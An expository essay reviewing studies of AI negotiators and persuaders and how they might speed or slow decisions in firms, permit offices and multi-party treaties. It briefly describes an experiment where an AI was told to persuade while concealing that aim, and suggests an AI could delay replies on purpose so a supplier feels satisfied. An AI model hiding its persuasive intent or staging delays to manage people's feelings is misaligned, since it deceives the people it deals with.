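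A more durable advantage might come from combining styles. In *Personality Engineering with AI Agents*, Vaccaro and Curhan (2026) point out that AI agents can be very warm and very dominant at once, even when the other side is hostile, which few people can manage. Such an agent might reach deals as often as a warm negotiator while getting terms as good as a dominant one's. Vaccaro and Curhan propose experiments to test this, and say the evidence is mixed on whether people respond to AI agents as they do to human negotiators.

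### People with an AI on their side

Few companies would let an AI make an important deal on its own, so it matters how people and their agents work together. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 243 people trade coloured chips in groups of three. Each colour was worth a different amount to each player, and players knew only their own values. On each of nine turns, one player proposed a swap and the other two accepted or declined.

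Everyone played three games, each with a different kind of optional help from the same Google model. The model could suggest a move as an adviser, comment on the player's planned move as a coach, or move on the player's behalf as a delegate.

| Help available | Offers accepted | Change in the group's gains, against no AI | Players who preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | 44% | +0.6 points | 44% |
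| Coach | 51% | +2.6 points | 15% |
| Delegate | 48% | +8.4 points | 19% |

The gains are percentages of the most a group could have earned, and groups without AI reached 53.7%. The delegate seems to have improved the terms, but its effect could be due to chance after accounting for the number of comparisons. The groups without AI also took part in an earlier experiment, so the comparison is weaker than it would have been with random assignment.

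The adviser and coach may have helped so little because of how players used them. Players asked the adviser for only about 55% of their proposals and changed 29% of what it suggested, more often making the trade smaller than larger. After hearing from the coach, only 30% changed their offer. Still, players most often chose the adviser for a future game, and some said they liked keeping control.

The game always lasted nine turns, so nobody could finish early, but it does show that help from an AI can take time. Players had 60 seconds for each proposal, and the model took more than 10 seconds to reply. A larger model bargained slightly better in simulations but took over 40 seconds, so the researchers couldn't use it. A player with an adviser has to wait for the suggestion, read it and then decide, which can take longer than acting alone. A delegate removes the reading and deciding, but fewer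 than one player in five preferred having one.

### Rounds and clock time

Most of these experiments provide little evidence about calendar time. Liang and Xu counted rounds and reported only that each took seconds. The MIT competition had no human negotiators to wait for, and Zhu and colleagues fixed the number of turns in advance. Vaccaro and Curhan observe that a negotiation experiment that takes months with people can run in hours with AI agents, though much of that difference comes from recruiting and scheduling the human participants.

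Parmar and Silpasuwanchai (2026), in *From Overload to Convergence*, measured clock time. They had 32 people negotiate a rental with GPT-4, which played the landlord. The parties discussed one, three, five or seven issues, such as which utilities the rent included. Each issue had seven possible answers, so one issue allowed 7 possible agreements, three allowed 343, and seven allowed 823,543.

The tenants did about as well with three issues as with one, but their results fell sharply at five and again at seven. Negotiations on more issues also took more rounds and more time, and people took longer to start typing after each message from the AI. The researchers ended every negotiation after 15 rounds or 15 minutes, so the measurements don't cover cases where people can consider an offer overnight or consult a colleague.

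Adding issues to a negotiation lets a skilled AI negotiator find exchanges that benefit both sides, such as a higher rent in return for a longer lease, but it also gives the person more to think about. The AI could probably save time by offering two or three complete packages and explaining how they differ.

Parmar and Silpasuwanchai tried another remedy, a display that estimated which options the landlord would accept. With seven issues, people reached an agreement after about 10 to 13 rounds instead of 12 to 15, and adding issues no longer worsened their results. However, everyone negotiated without the display first, so practice may explain some of the improvement. It is also unclear whether the display saved any time, because the paper reports shorter conversations in one place and longer ones in another.

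A simple example shows how differently skill and delegation affect the length of a negotiation. Suppose two managers negotiate by email and take a day over each of six messages, so they finish in six days. If an AI replaces one of them and answers at once, the other still needs three days for three messages. If the AI is also skilled enough to reach agreement in four messages, the time falls to two days. If AIs replace both managers, six messages might take a minute, and cutting them to four would save about 20 seconds. The managers would then have to read and approve the contract, and if each took a day, one after the other, the whole process would last two days.

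## How people respond when the other side is an AI

In the debater experiments, the listeners didn't know whether they were chatting with a person or an AI. A planning officer who corresponds with a developer's AI will probably know it's an AI, and may also know that such systems have beaten world-champion debaters. The officer might then trust the AI's arguments less and take longer over them. If enough people react this way, more persuasive AI could slow some decisions.

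### The case for distrusting strong arguments

A convincing argument is evidence for a claim only if false claims are harder to argue for than true ones. Suppose an official thinks a project is 30% likely to be safe. If a human consultant can make a convincing case for 90% of safe projects and 30% of unsafe ones, hearing such a case should raise the official's estimate to 56%. If an AI can make an equally convincing case for 99% of safe projects and 95% of unsafe ones, hearing its case should raise the estimate only to 31%. The facts in the AI's case could still change the official's mind, but only after someone had checked them.

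The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander reached a similar conclusion from experience in the essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2019). Alexander used to read fringe books about ancient history and found them convincing, then was just as convinced by the rebuttals, and then by the replies to the rebuttals. Since feeling convinced was no guide to the truth, Alexander decided to accept what professional historians believe. An official can't fully adopt this policy, because there is rarely an established expert view about a particular building site, and the applicant is still waiting for an answer.

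Economists call a related problem adverse selection. The offers people receive are often the ones they should refuse, because owners of used machines, for example, are keenest to sell the bad ones. Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey proved an extreme version, the no-trade theorem, in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge* (1982). Suppose two investors own shares in the same company, and neither needs cash or wants to change how much risk they bear. One offers to sell at $50, and the other's research puts the value at $55. The buyer should ask why the seller is offering, since the only possible reason is information that the shares are worth less than $50. If the buyer accepts anyway, the seller should wonder what the buyer knows. Milgrom and Stokey showed that if the two started with the same beliefs and both understand this reasoning, they cannot both expect to gain from a trade.

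A supplier who negotiates with a much better-informed AI has a similar worry. If the buyer's AI proposes replacing a fixed price with one that follows the price of steel, the supplier should suspect that the AI predicts steel will get cheaper. But the theorem assumes that the parties have no other reason to trade. A buyer who needs 500 steel doors has another reason, so the supplier can reasonably expect that some deal would benefit both of them. The supplier should mainly be wary of terms that shift money or risk from one side to the other.

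The sensible precautions all take time. An official could check every claim, but at ten minutes each, the 37 claims an AI makes in a typical conversation would take about six hours. The official could also refuse to decide during the conversation. This should work fairly well, since about 60% of an AI's effect on opinions disappears within a month, but the wait could add a month to the decision. Or the official could ask someone who hasn't talked to the AI. Suppose a finance director would take five days to decide on a human's proposal and one day on an AI's. If the director then waits a week for a consultant's opinion, the AI's proposal takes eight days.

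### Labels and disclosures

Learning that an AI wrote a message does not in itself make people suspicious. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans a message written by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some readers that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing.

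The messages raised support by 9.7 points on average, and the labels made no significant difference. Compared with no label, the AI label is unlikely to have reduced the effect by more than about two points. Most readers believed the label they saw. Older readers, however, responded about three points less to a message with an AI label than to one with a human label. The researchers ran the study in July 2024 and chose policies that few people had strong views about, so the results may not hold for today's AIs or for subjects people care about.

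The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) reports that earlier studies disagree. In one, people liked vaccine messages less when they were labeled as AI-written, and in another they judged the same arguments less persuasive with AI labels than with human labels. However, Gallegos and colleagues point out that people's ratings of a message don't necessarily match its effect on their views. An official might complain that an AI wrote a submission and still come to agree with it.

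Telling people what an AI is trying to do affects its persuasiveness much more than telling them that it is an AI. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults chat with the same persuasive AI about one of 60 policies. One group got no label, and their support for the policy rose by 12.6 points. A second group saw a prominent notice that they were talking to an AI, as European Union law has required since August 2026, and their support rose by 13.1 points. A third group also read that the AI had instructions to change their opinion and to hide this aim, and saw the instructions themselves. Their support rose by 6.3 points.

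The notice probably failed because people could already tell that they were talking to an AI. At least 98% of each group realised this, including those who saw no label. The fuller warning made people argue back more and think worse of the campaign behind the AI. People who read it also spent more time in the chat and sent an average of 3.4 messages instead of 3.0. The experiment can't show whether they objected to the AI's attempt to persuade them or to the fact that it had been instructed to conceal the attempt.

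A permit officer knows without being warned that the applicant's AI is arguing for the permit. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite earlier research suggesting that disclosure adds little when the persuader's intent is already obvious. The officer may therefore already be discounting the AI's arguments, and an effect of around six points may be a better guide than one of 13. But the officer probably discounts a human consultant's arguments too, so the AI could still be the better advocate.

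### Bargaining with players labelled as AI

In bargaining, a label alone can make a substantial difference. Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, had 2,234 Americans play in groups of three. Each group had up to two minutes to divide 12 points, and any two players could make a deal that left the third with nothing. A deal became final once its members had held it for ten seconds. Each point was worth 25.5 pence at the start and fell steadily to zero by the end, so everyone had a reason to hurry. Players couldn't talk, only propose and accept divisions.

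The screen labelled each opponent as a human or an AI, but every player was human. In groups with both labels, players labelled as AI earned 72.5 pence per round, about 18% less than the 87.9 pence earned by those labelled as human. The AI-labelled players joined 83.5% of final agreements, compared with 88.2% for the others. Being left out of agreements explains only 29% of the gap in earnings, and the rest came from worse terms in the agreements they joined. When human-labelled players had one opponent with each label, they first offered 3.3 points to the one labelled as human and 2.4 to the one labelled as AI.

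Playing together for ten rounds did not clearly reduce the gap. The gap was still 14.8 pence when the researchers described the AIs as acting for people who had delegated their decisions, compared with 16.0 pence for independent AIs. A company that sends an AI to negotiate may therefore get worse offers even if everyone knows the company will bear the loss. A very good AI negotiator might more than make up for this, but the experiment held skill constant and so did not test that possibility.

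Godazgar and colleagues did not set out to compare how long agreements took, but the payments allow a rough comparison because the points lost value at a steady rate. Agreements that included all three players took about 20 seconds on average when everyone was labelled human and about 23 seconds when everyone was labelled AI. The difference is small enough to be chance. Provisional deals between two AI-labelled players broke down 18% of the time, compared with 13% for two human-labelled players, which could account for a few seconds. However, the players lost money every second, while a purchasing manager who distrusts an AI can often put off replying for a week at little cost.

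*Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026) studied people bargaining with a real AI, GPT-5.4. The 78 participants, most of them students in Osaka, took turns with an opponent proposing how to split 100 points. Each rejection cut one side's payoff by 40% and the other's by 60%, and both got nothing after three rejections. On average, people offered the AI 38 points and other people 42. Still, they reached agreement at the first offer about equally often, in 85% of games against the AI and 88% against people.

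Among the games that continued after a rejection, 11 of the 15 between two people ended with no deal, compared with 5 of the 38 against the AI. The samples are small, but an AI negotiator might help most after talks have started badly, perhaps because it is less likely to reject a reasonable counter-offer out of resentment.

In a third version, the AI's earnings could increase another participant's pay. People then accepted 98% of the AI's opening offers instead of 86% and reached agreement significantly sooner, but they did not offer the AI any more than before. Knowing that a person benefits may make people readier to accept an AI's offer without making them more generous to it, which fits with the result that describing AI players as delegates made little difference to the gap in earnings. Ozkes, Hanaki and colleagues, in *Ultimatum Bargaining*, also found that people gave up more money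 when a human benefited from an algorithm's earnings, although they generally treated human and algorithmic opponents alike.

An AI label changes how people bargain but not how they respond to an argument. One likely reason is that a message contains the same facts whoever wrote it, and readers lose nothing by agreeing. A bargainer who gives less to an AI can keep more, and may feel less guilty than if the other side were a person. Bargainers also have to predict what the other side will accept, and an AI label may change that prediction. In the three-player game, players could also easily choose someone else. The experiments therefore give little reason to think that an AI label makes officials resist sound arguments, but more reason to expect hard bargaining over money.

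### Training people to resist

Training can make people harder to persuade. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested a tutorial in which people act as a language model in training. They predict words, imitate sample answers and choose between responses to earn a higher reward. A comparison group watched a video about the history of AI. The 274 participants then dealt with an AI that asked for a charity donation, tried to get money from them for no stated purpose, or recommended hotels.

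The tutorial cut the odds of being persuaded by 42%. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so an AI that would otherwise persuade half of people would persuade about 37% after the tutorial. The true reduction could be anywhere from 4% to 65%, and participants met the AI soon after the tutorial, so it is unclear how long the effect lasts. After the tutorial, the AI also seemed to persuade fewer people to donate to charity, which suggests that trained officials might resist good projects as well as bad ones.

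The training took time and also slowed some later decisions. People who had done the tutorial spent about a third longer with the AI that recommended hotels. With the AI that asked for money, they took slightly more turns but tended to spend less time on each, though neither difference was statistically significant. Choosing carefully between several reasonable options may take longer than refusing a suspicious request.

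Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, also found that pressure can slow people down. They asked 320 people to judge questions such as whether a student would pass a class. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, and most also read an explanation that was neutral, fairly persuasive or extremely persuasive. People followed the prediction more often when it came with a neutral explanation than when it had none, but the extremely persuasive explanations seemed to add less. People also took much longer to answer after reading the extremely persuasive explanations, although the times varied a lot and the researchers had not planned this comparison.

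The extra time did not make their judgments more accurate. An official who hesitates because an AI is too insistent may therefore delay the decision without improving it. But the most persuasive explanations contained exaggerated and manipulative language, which a superhuman persuader would probably avoid. People would then have no reason to distrust its tone, so any suspicion would have to come from knowing what the AI could do.

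### Suppliers and automated buyers

A supplier has reasons both to distrust an automated buyer and to agree with it quickly. Fu and colleagues review an experiment by Erlei and colleagues in which many people preferred to bargain with a human even when it cost them money. They also review one by Shen and Jin in which consumers adjusted their counter-offers less when they bargained with an algorithm, because they assumed that its offers were more accurate and better informed. If suppliers make the same assumption, they might haggle less and agree sooner, possibly on worse terms.

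Experience could make people more cautious. Suppose a supplier asks for $100,000 and the buyer's AI accepts within two seconds. The supplier will probably conclude that the price was too low and ask for more next time, which could start a longer negotiation. The AI might avoid this by making a counter-offer first, or even by waiting a day, deliberately adding delay so that the supplier feels satisfied with the price.

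Even suppliers who are not suspicious of an AI negotiator need time to calculate costs and get a price approved. An article on the website Human Progress, *contract negotiation bots could soon be on both sides of the table*, describes software that can run 2,000 negotiations at once while giving vendors time to prepare bids and counter-offers. The buyer no longer waits for its own staff, but it still waits for each supplier.

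### Advisers on both sides

The supplier could also use an AI adviser to check the other side's claims, compare the offer with earlier contracts and point out terms that shift risk. The adviser might do in a few minutes what would take a person six hours. How much time this saves overall depends on what the supplier would have done without the adviser. Suppose a manager takes a day to consider each offer, a lawyer takes another five days, and reading the adviser's comments takes a quarter of a day.

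| Supplier's practice | Offers to consider | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| The manager decides alone | 3 | 3 days |
| The manager consults a lawyer about each offer | 3 | 18 days |
| The manager consults an AI adviser about each offer | 3 | 3.75 days |
| The AI adviser also finds objections that lead to two more offers | 5 | 6.25 days |
| The supplier's AI negotiates and the manager approves the contract | 1 | 1 day |

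An AI adviser saves a lot of time if it replaces a lawyer, but it adds a step if a manager would otherwise have decided alone. The slower decision may still be worth it if the adviser catches a bad contract term. Nobody seems to have measured which effect is more common. The bargaining experiments lasted minutes, and the persuasion experiments timed chats and single answers. No experiment appears to have compared how many days it takes to sign a contract when neither side, one side or both sides have an AI adviser. None of these studies included officials.

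Managers would also need to trust the AI adviser. It might be easier to persuade than they are, or it might share the blind spots of the other side's AI if both use the same model. Managers could guard against this by also asking another company's model, but they would then have to read two sets of comments that might disagree. Some would still want a lawyer for a large contract, in which case the AI adviser would save time only if it shortened the lawyer's work.

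People may be more willing to let an AI act for them once they find that it doesn't have to harm the other side. In the chip-trading game, Zhu and colleagues found that when some players delegated their moves to an AI, players acting for themselves gained 21.6% more, because the AI proposed better trades for everyone. They suggest letting an AI act while its owner keeps the right to veto a move for a limited time. With a one-day veto period, an owner who had no objection would delay a deal by at most a day, but an owner worried about the other side's AI might insist on a week.

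## Records of how long organisations take to decide

Experiments on persuasion and negotiation last minutes or hours, but organisations often spend months on a major decision. *How Long Does It Take To Make a Decision* (Hickson, 1986) reports the largest set of timings, which covers 150 strategic decisions in Britain. These decisions took between a month and four years, and usually about 12 months. Most were interrupted, which made them take longer.

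These were large decisions, such as buying a new generation of aircraft, launching a beer or closing a geriatric ward. Hickson, Butler and colleagues (1991), in *Organizacion y Decision*, explain how a team at the University of Bradford collected them. Thirty organisations took part, 17 private and 13 public. Each chief executive proposed some important decisions, and the researchers chose five of them. For 144 decisions they interviewed managers who had been closely involved. For the other six, a researcher visited the organisations every week for two to three years and watched three of the decisions as they happened.

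The cases suggest that conflicting interests can delay a decision more than large sums of money. An insurance group approved an unprecedented share issue without trouble, because a few finance specialists could compare the calculations. A local council had much more difficulty merging departments, because the merger threatened many people's jobs and nobody had firm figures. Hickson's team also found that resistance from influential people was a leading cause of delay, which a persuader could try to reduce. But they also recorded delays because decisions had to wait behind other business.

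Cray, Mallory and colleagues (1988), in *Sporadic, Fluid and Constricted Processes*, sorted 136 of the cases behind the 12-month figure into three groups of similar size. Some decisions stopped and started, some moved steadily through formal meetings, and some stayed within a small circle of people.

An older North American study, *The Structure of "Unstructured" Decision Processes* (Mintzberg, Raisinghani and Théoret, 1976), points to similar durations. It examined 25 decisions, including choosing jets for a regional airline and firing a star announcer. According to a blog's summary, *incremental decision process model* (2013), most took more than a year and a third took more than two. Mintzberg and colleagues found that disagreements delayed decisions by interrupting the process.

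### Uncertain dates

None of these figures measures decision latency exactly. The Bradford team counted from the first action that anyone remembered, not from a request for an answer, so a supplier who makes an offer in the eleventh month of a 12-month debate may hear back within weeks. Hickson considers it virtually impossible to define when a decision begins and ends. Langley, Mintzberg and colleagues (1995) question whether organisational decisions are identifiable products of separate processes. If they are right, the 12 months partly reflect which event managers chose as the start.

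Managers may also misremember. *An Empirical Foundation of Strategic Decision-Making Processes* (Papadakis, 2002) covers 70 investment decisions by Greek manufacturers. Papadakis tried to reduce this problem by choosing recent decisions and checking managers' accounts against minutes and reports, but warns that studies based on recall have inherent limits. In both the British and Greek studies, chief executives suggested which decisions to study, and they probably chose decisions that were larger and slower than usual.

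The British decisions date from the mid-1960s to about 1980, before companies had email. Later research hasn't produced a clear replacement for these figures. Elbanna, Thanos and Jansen reviewed 87 studies in *A Literature Review of the Strategic Decision-Making Context* (2020). They found contradictory results, and few of the studies followed decisions over time. Twelve months is therefore a rough guide to how long a major decision takes, and probably too long for an ordinary purchase.

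### Fast and slow computer companies

Eisenhardt's *Making Fast Strategic Decisions in High-Velocity Environments* (1989) provides more precise timings, from eight American microcomputer companies in 1984 and 1985. The researchers interviewed every member of each top management team separately. They timed each decision from the first deliberate step, such as scheduling a meeting, until the company committed to act. Executives mostly agreed on the dates. The paper uses pseudonyms for the companies.

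| Company | Decision | Months | Options considered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triumph | Whether to change strategy | 1.5 | 4 at once |
| Triumph | What the next product should be | 1.5 | 2 at once |
| Forefront | Whether to develop a new product | 2 | 3 at once |
| Zap | Whether to form an alliance or go public | 3 | 4 at once |
| Promise | Whether to change strategy | 4 | 3 at once |
| Omicron | What the new strategy should be | 6 | 2 at once |
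| Omicron | Whether to change strategy | 12 | 2 at once |
| Neutron | Whether to form an alliance | 12 | 2 in turn |
| Alpha | Whether to develop an IBM-compatible product | 12 | 2 in turn |
| Presidential | Whether to develop a new product | 18 | 2 in turn |

The five fast decisions took an average of 2.4 months and the five slow ones took 12. Eisenhardt's text gives averages of 2.8 and 14 months, which don't match the individual figures, but the slow companies took five times as long by either set of averages.

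Harder questions do not explain why the slow companies took longer. In six weeks, Triumph chose a new strategy and a product, scheduled three product releases and rewrote the annual budget. Omicron took 18 months to choose a new strategy and still had no budget or engineering plan for it.

Fast companies used more information than slow ones, and it was about their current operations. Their executives followed orders, cash, stock levels and engineering progress daily or weekly, and held an average of 2.5 regular operations meetings a week, compared with one at the slow companies. Omicron instead spent about six months forecasting technical trends. An AI working inside a company could keep these operating figures up to date and warn of trouble early, as Zap's computer model did when it predicted a cash shortage, which prompted the decision to seek an alliance. A supplier's AI would normally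 have no access to such figures, however persuasive it was.

Considering several options at once also saved time. Zap negotiated with several possible partners while it explored bank loans, venture capital and a share offering. When its preferred partner withdrew, it quickly made a deal with another. Presidential worked on one product plan for nine months, and when that plan collapsed, it needed another five months to find a replacement. An internal AI could analyse four plans in parallel. An outside persuader could offer several versions of its own proposal, but has little reason to help develop a competitor's.

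The chief executive of every fast company had an experienced adviser to test ideas on. Most were senior colleagues who had little need to prove themselves, but Triumph's chief executive hired a consultant after finding nobody suitable in the company. Eisenhardt thinks these advisers helped partly by giving the chief executive the confidence to act. An AI could know more about the industry than any of them, and a company might trust its own AI in this role, but it would have good reason not to trust one that worked for a supplier.

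The fast companies also had a rule for ending disagreements. Executives first tried to agree, and if they couldn't, the chief executive decided, often with the vice-president most concerned. They argued about as much as executives at the slow companies, and their chief executives were not consistently more powerful. An AI could recommend such a rule or point out that a discussion was repeating itself, but only the company can give someone the final say. An outside persuader has to work with whatever rule the company has, so if everyone has a veto, it must convince everyone.

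Persuasion might have helped most at Omicron and Presidential, where executives waited for a consensus that came only after opponents had left the company, though those opponents may have been right. Winning over Omicron's marketing chief in the first month might have saved the company most of a year. The marketing chief would have been harder to persuade than a stranger in a 14-minute chat, having known the business and resisted for about a year.

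Deadlines ended two other slow decisions. As Alpha's annual meeting approached, its chief executive chose a product that nobody had seriously analysed. Omicron's chief executive, under pressure from the board, chose a strategy without ever discussing it within the company. An outside negotiator can create a deadline by making an offer that expires, but the resulting decision may be worse.

Eisenhardt studied only eight companies in one industry, which was enough to suggest these explanations but not to test them. The fast companies also performed better, but this may be because successful companies find decisions easier. Bourgeois and Eisenhardt had earlier studied four microcomputer companies in *Strategic Decision Processes in High Velocity Environments*, and also concluded that successful ones decide carefully but quickly.

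### Newer evidence from chief executives

A larger and more recent study, *How Do CEOs Make Strategy?* (Yang, Christensen and colleagues, 2020), found that careful analysis does take time. In 2017 and 2018 the researchers interviewed 262 heads and senior executives of manufacturing companies, all of whom had studied at Harvard Business School, and scored how systematically each company made strategy. A company that scored one standard deviation higher took about a quarter longer over each decision, but made more decisions over five years and carried them out no more slowly.

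The extra time was mainly associated with gathering evidence, comparing alternatives and holding structured meetings. This doesn't necessarily contradict Eisenhardt's findings, because the fast companies she studied relied on current figures and brief comparisons rather than long studies. If an AI did all the extra analysis instantly, the more systematic company would save about a fifth of its time, but it might not want to give up the analysis. Yang, Christensen and colleagues (2025) found in a later version of the study, *How do chief executive officers make strategy?*, that more systematic companies grew faster and were more profitable.

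The American Association for Physician Leadership's *Problem Solving* describes a survey in which respondents considered decision-making at their companies too slow more than 45% of the time. This figure reflects opinions rather than measured decision times, but it suggests that executives might be receptive to persuaders who offer a faster process.

### Why persuasion often fails inside organisations

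A quick decision saves little time if the organisation soon abandons it. Nutt (1999), in *Surprising but true*, checked whether 356 decisions by American and Canadian organisations were still in use after two years. Success depended strongly on how managers tried to get people to accept the decision.

| Method | Decisions | Still in full use after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | 26 | 92% |
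| Participation | 63 | 73% |
| Persuasion | 133 | 47% |
| Edict | 132 | 35% |

Nutt uses "persuasion" to mean that experts worked out a solution and managers then tried to sell it. With an edict, managers simply announced the decision. Participation gave the people affected a role on a task force. In an intervention, a manager showed people that the organisation could do better, usually by comparing it with similar ones, and then explained how the proposed change would help. For example, one hospital's trustees feared that a burns unit would cost too much. Its chief executive showed them how to cover the cost, and how other hospitals had gained prestige and attracted doctors by opening such units.

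These differences could greatly affect how long decisions take. If each attempt took 12 months and an organisation started again whenever a decision fell out of full use, it would need an average of 25.5 months with persuasion and 13 with intervention, not counting the time taken to notice each failure. Nutt also writes that intervening at the start cut the length of the process "by 300 percent". A length of time cannot fall by more than 100%, so it is unclear how much time this saved.

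Managers chose their own methods, so the comparison doesn't prove that intervention caused the success. Nutt reports that intervention's advantage held regardless of urgency, importance or initial resistance. Top managers who intervened succeeded every time and middle managers 75% of the time, so authority seems to have helped too.

Persuasion often failed because good arguments did not address people's worries about their jobs or other interests. An AI that wrote better arguments for a finished plan might therefore achieve less than its laboratory results suggest. It could probably do more by collecting comparisons with similar organisations, since these made intervention convincing. When managers involved everyone affected, even just to comment, 95% of decisions remained in full use, but managers often avoided participation because it took too long. An AI could speed it up by interviewing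 500 employees in an afternoon, although they might not feel that talking to software had given them a say.

### Waiting for the next meeting

A proposal may have to wait for a meeting even when everyone would approve it. If it becomes ready at a random moment, it waits, on average, for half the interval between meetings. If a finance committee, an executive committee and a board must approve it in turn, and each meets every four weeks, it waits about two weeks for each, or about six weeks in total. If members want papers a week before each meeting, the total rises to nine weeks.

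| Each body meets | Wait for one body | Wait for three in turn | Three in turn, papers due a week ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every week | 0.5 weeks | 1.5 weeks | 4.5 weeks |
| Every four weeks | 2 weeks | 6 weeks | 9 weeks |
| Every quarter | 6.5 weeks | 19.5 weeks | 22.5 weeks |

Six weeks is about 12% of a 12-month decision, but Triumph's whole change of strategy took only that long. Its executives met every Monday, so a new question waited an average of three and a half days for a meeting.

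Irregular meetings make the wait longer. A board that alternates between gaps of two weeks and six weeks meets every four weeks on average, but a proposal waits an average of 2.5 weeks, because it is three times as likely to become ready during a long gap. The order of meetings also affects the wait. If the three bodies meet a week apart in the order in which they must approve a proposal, the total wait is four weeks. The reverse order takes eight weeks, so an organisation could save four weeks by rearranging its calendar.

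Fixed meeting dates also make it hard to benefit from small time savings. If a committee meets every four weeks, finishing a paper a week earlier gives it a one-in-four chance of reaching an earlier meeting, and otherwise saves no time. Saving two hours of conversation, roughly what an AI might save compared with a human debater, gives it a 0.3% chance.

A good advocate can save more time by preventing a second meeting. Suppose each of the three bodies has a 30% chance of postponing a proposal until its next meeting because a question is unanswered. Postponements then add about five weeks on average. If an AI anticipated enough questions to reduce that chance to 10%, postponements would add a little over one week.

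A special meeting can avoid most of the wait. The chair can often call one, so an outside persuader may need to convince only one person that the matter is urgent. If all three bodies met together within a week, they would save at least five of the six weeks. But members have limited time, so a chair could not call special meetings for every applicant whose AI made the case sound urgent.

Some bodies can also decide by circulation, with members approving a document separately instead of meeting. Delaware law, which governs many large American companies, allows this if every director consents. A persuader must therefore win over all of them, and a single refusal sends the proposal back to the ordinary meeting schedule. If each of nine directors independently has a 95% chance of signing within a week, all nine sign 63% of the time. If each has a 99% chance, all nine sign 91% of the time. Many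 public bodies can't use this method, because open-meeting laws require them to give notice and decide in public.

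## Coalitions and treaties: agreement among many parties

One director who refuses to sign can delay a proposal until the next board meeting. Coalitions and treaties often need many parties to sign, and usually nobody has the authority to overrule one that refuses.

Suppose a treaty takes effect once 27 governments are ready to sign, and each needs four weeks on average. Suppose also that their times are independent and exponentially distributed, so a government that isn't ready today has the same chance of being ready next week however long it has already taken. The first is ready after an average of 4/27 weeks, or about a day. The second takes another 4/26 weeks, and so on until only one remains, which takes four more weeks. The average total is

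4 × (1/27 + 1/26 + … + 1/2 + 1) = 15.6 weeks

| Governments that must be ready | Average wait | Average wait if all are twice as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 14 of 27 | 2.8 weeks | 1.4 weeks |
| 15 of 27 | 3.2 weeks | 1.6 weeks |
| 26 of 27 | 11.6 weeks | 5.8 weeks |
| All 27 | 15.6 weeks | 7.8 weeks |

The European Union can make many decisions when 15 of its 27 members agree and represent at least 65% of its population, but it needs all 27 to agree on taxes and foreign policy.

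An AI that made every government twice as fast would halve the wait for agreement. Helping most of them may save very little if one is much slower than the rest. Suppose 26 governments each take an average of four weeks to decide and one more averages 30. The average wait for all 27 is then 33.6 weeks. If the 26 could decide immediately, the wait would fall by only 3.6 weeks, whereas doubling the speed of the slow one would save more than 12.

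NATO's latest expansion followed this pattern. Its 30 members signed the protocols to admit Finland and Sweden on 5 July 2022, and 28 of them ratified within 12 weeks. Hungary and Turkey took until the following spring to approve Finland and until early 2024, 20 months after the signing, to approve Sweden. *Commitment and Conflict in Unanimity Bargaining* (Miettinen and Vanberg, 2024) notes that expert observers saw the Turkish president's public objections as an attempt to win concessions from the United States and other members. The last party to agree has the most leverage, because the others' approval has no effect without it. Parties therefore have a reason to delay, which the calculation for 27 governments leaves out.

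### Majority rule and unanimity

In theory, requiring everyone's consent need not cause delay. *Bargaining in Legislatures* (Baron and Ferejohn, 1989) introduced the standard model, which extends Rubinstein's two-party bargaining to larger groups. *Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining* (Miller and Vanberg, 2014) used a version in which three people divide £20. One of them, chosen at random, proposes a division and everyone votes. If the proposal fails, half the money disappears and the group tries again.

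Someone who votes no can expect a third of the remaining £10, or £3.33. Under majority rule, the proposer needs one other vote, so the model predicts that the proposer offers £3.33 to one person and nothing to the other, and keeps £16.67. Under unanimity, the proposer has to offer £3.33 to both and keeps £13.33. The first proposal passes under either rule.

Real people reject more proposals than this. Miller and Vanberg had 101 participants in Oxford play in groups of three or seven. Under majority rule, 88% of first-round proposals passed in the small groups and 75% in the large ones. Under unanimity, the figures were 74% and 67%. Many people refused anything below an equal share, and proposers in large groups asked for more relative to an equal share. An AI adviser could warn a proposer that an offer was likely to fail, but a proposer who hoped to keep more might ignore the warning. Miller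 and Vanberg also cite earlier experiments in which proposers gained more power when the players could talk, so a persuasive negotiator might use conversation to get a larger share rather than a quicker deal.

Unanimity also makes people talk longer. In the experiment reported in *Legislative bargaining with costly communication*, groups spent more time talking when everyone had to agree, even though every second of conversation raised the chance that the game would end before anyone could make a proposal.

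Miettinen and Vanberg explain how requiring unanimity can cause delay even when nobody has secrets. In their model, each party may announce before a session the least it will accept. Sometimes the announcement binds the party, perhaps because voters would punish a retreat, and sometimes the party finds an excuse to back down. In one equilibrium, every party bets that all the others will back down, and demands so much that a deal is possible only if at most one announcement holds. If each announcement has a 10% chance of holding, three parties need an average of 1.03 sessions to reach a deal, seven need 1.2 and 27 need 4.3.

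Under unanimity, an equilibrium with delay always exists. The parties may also reach a deal without delay, but only if announcements are reliable enough that nobody gains by betting that the others will back down. Announcements must be more reliable when there are more parties. Miettinen and Vanberg (2020), in *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining*, add that unanimity does the most damage when there are many parties and long gaps between sessions.

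An AI could help negotiators back down from public positions by finding respectable excuses. Miettinen and Vanberg give the example of a climate negotiator whose public position rests on an estimate of the country's emissions, and who gains room to compromise when new research revises the estimate. If such excuses reduced the chance that an announcement holds from 10% to 5%, the average for 27 parties would fall from 4.3 sessions to 1.65, saving almost three months if sessions were monthly.

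A change in the voting rule would reduce delay more. If the parties can make a deal without any one member, the delay in this model disappears, because the others leave out whoever demands the most. In *Multilateral War of Attrition with Majority Rule*, Eraslan, Evdokimov and Niu (2023) similarly find that when a chair needs the support of only one of two rivals, delay can occur only if both rivals demand exactly the same share. However, a party that the others can leave out may get nothing, and the bargaining experiments with AI labels suggest that a party represented by an AI would run a slightly higher risk of this.

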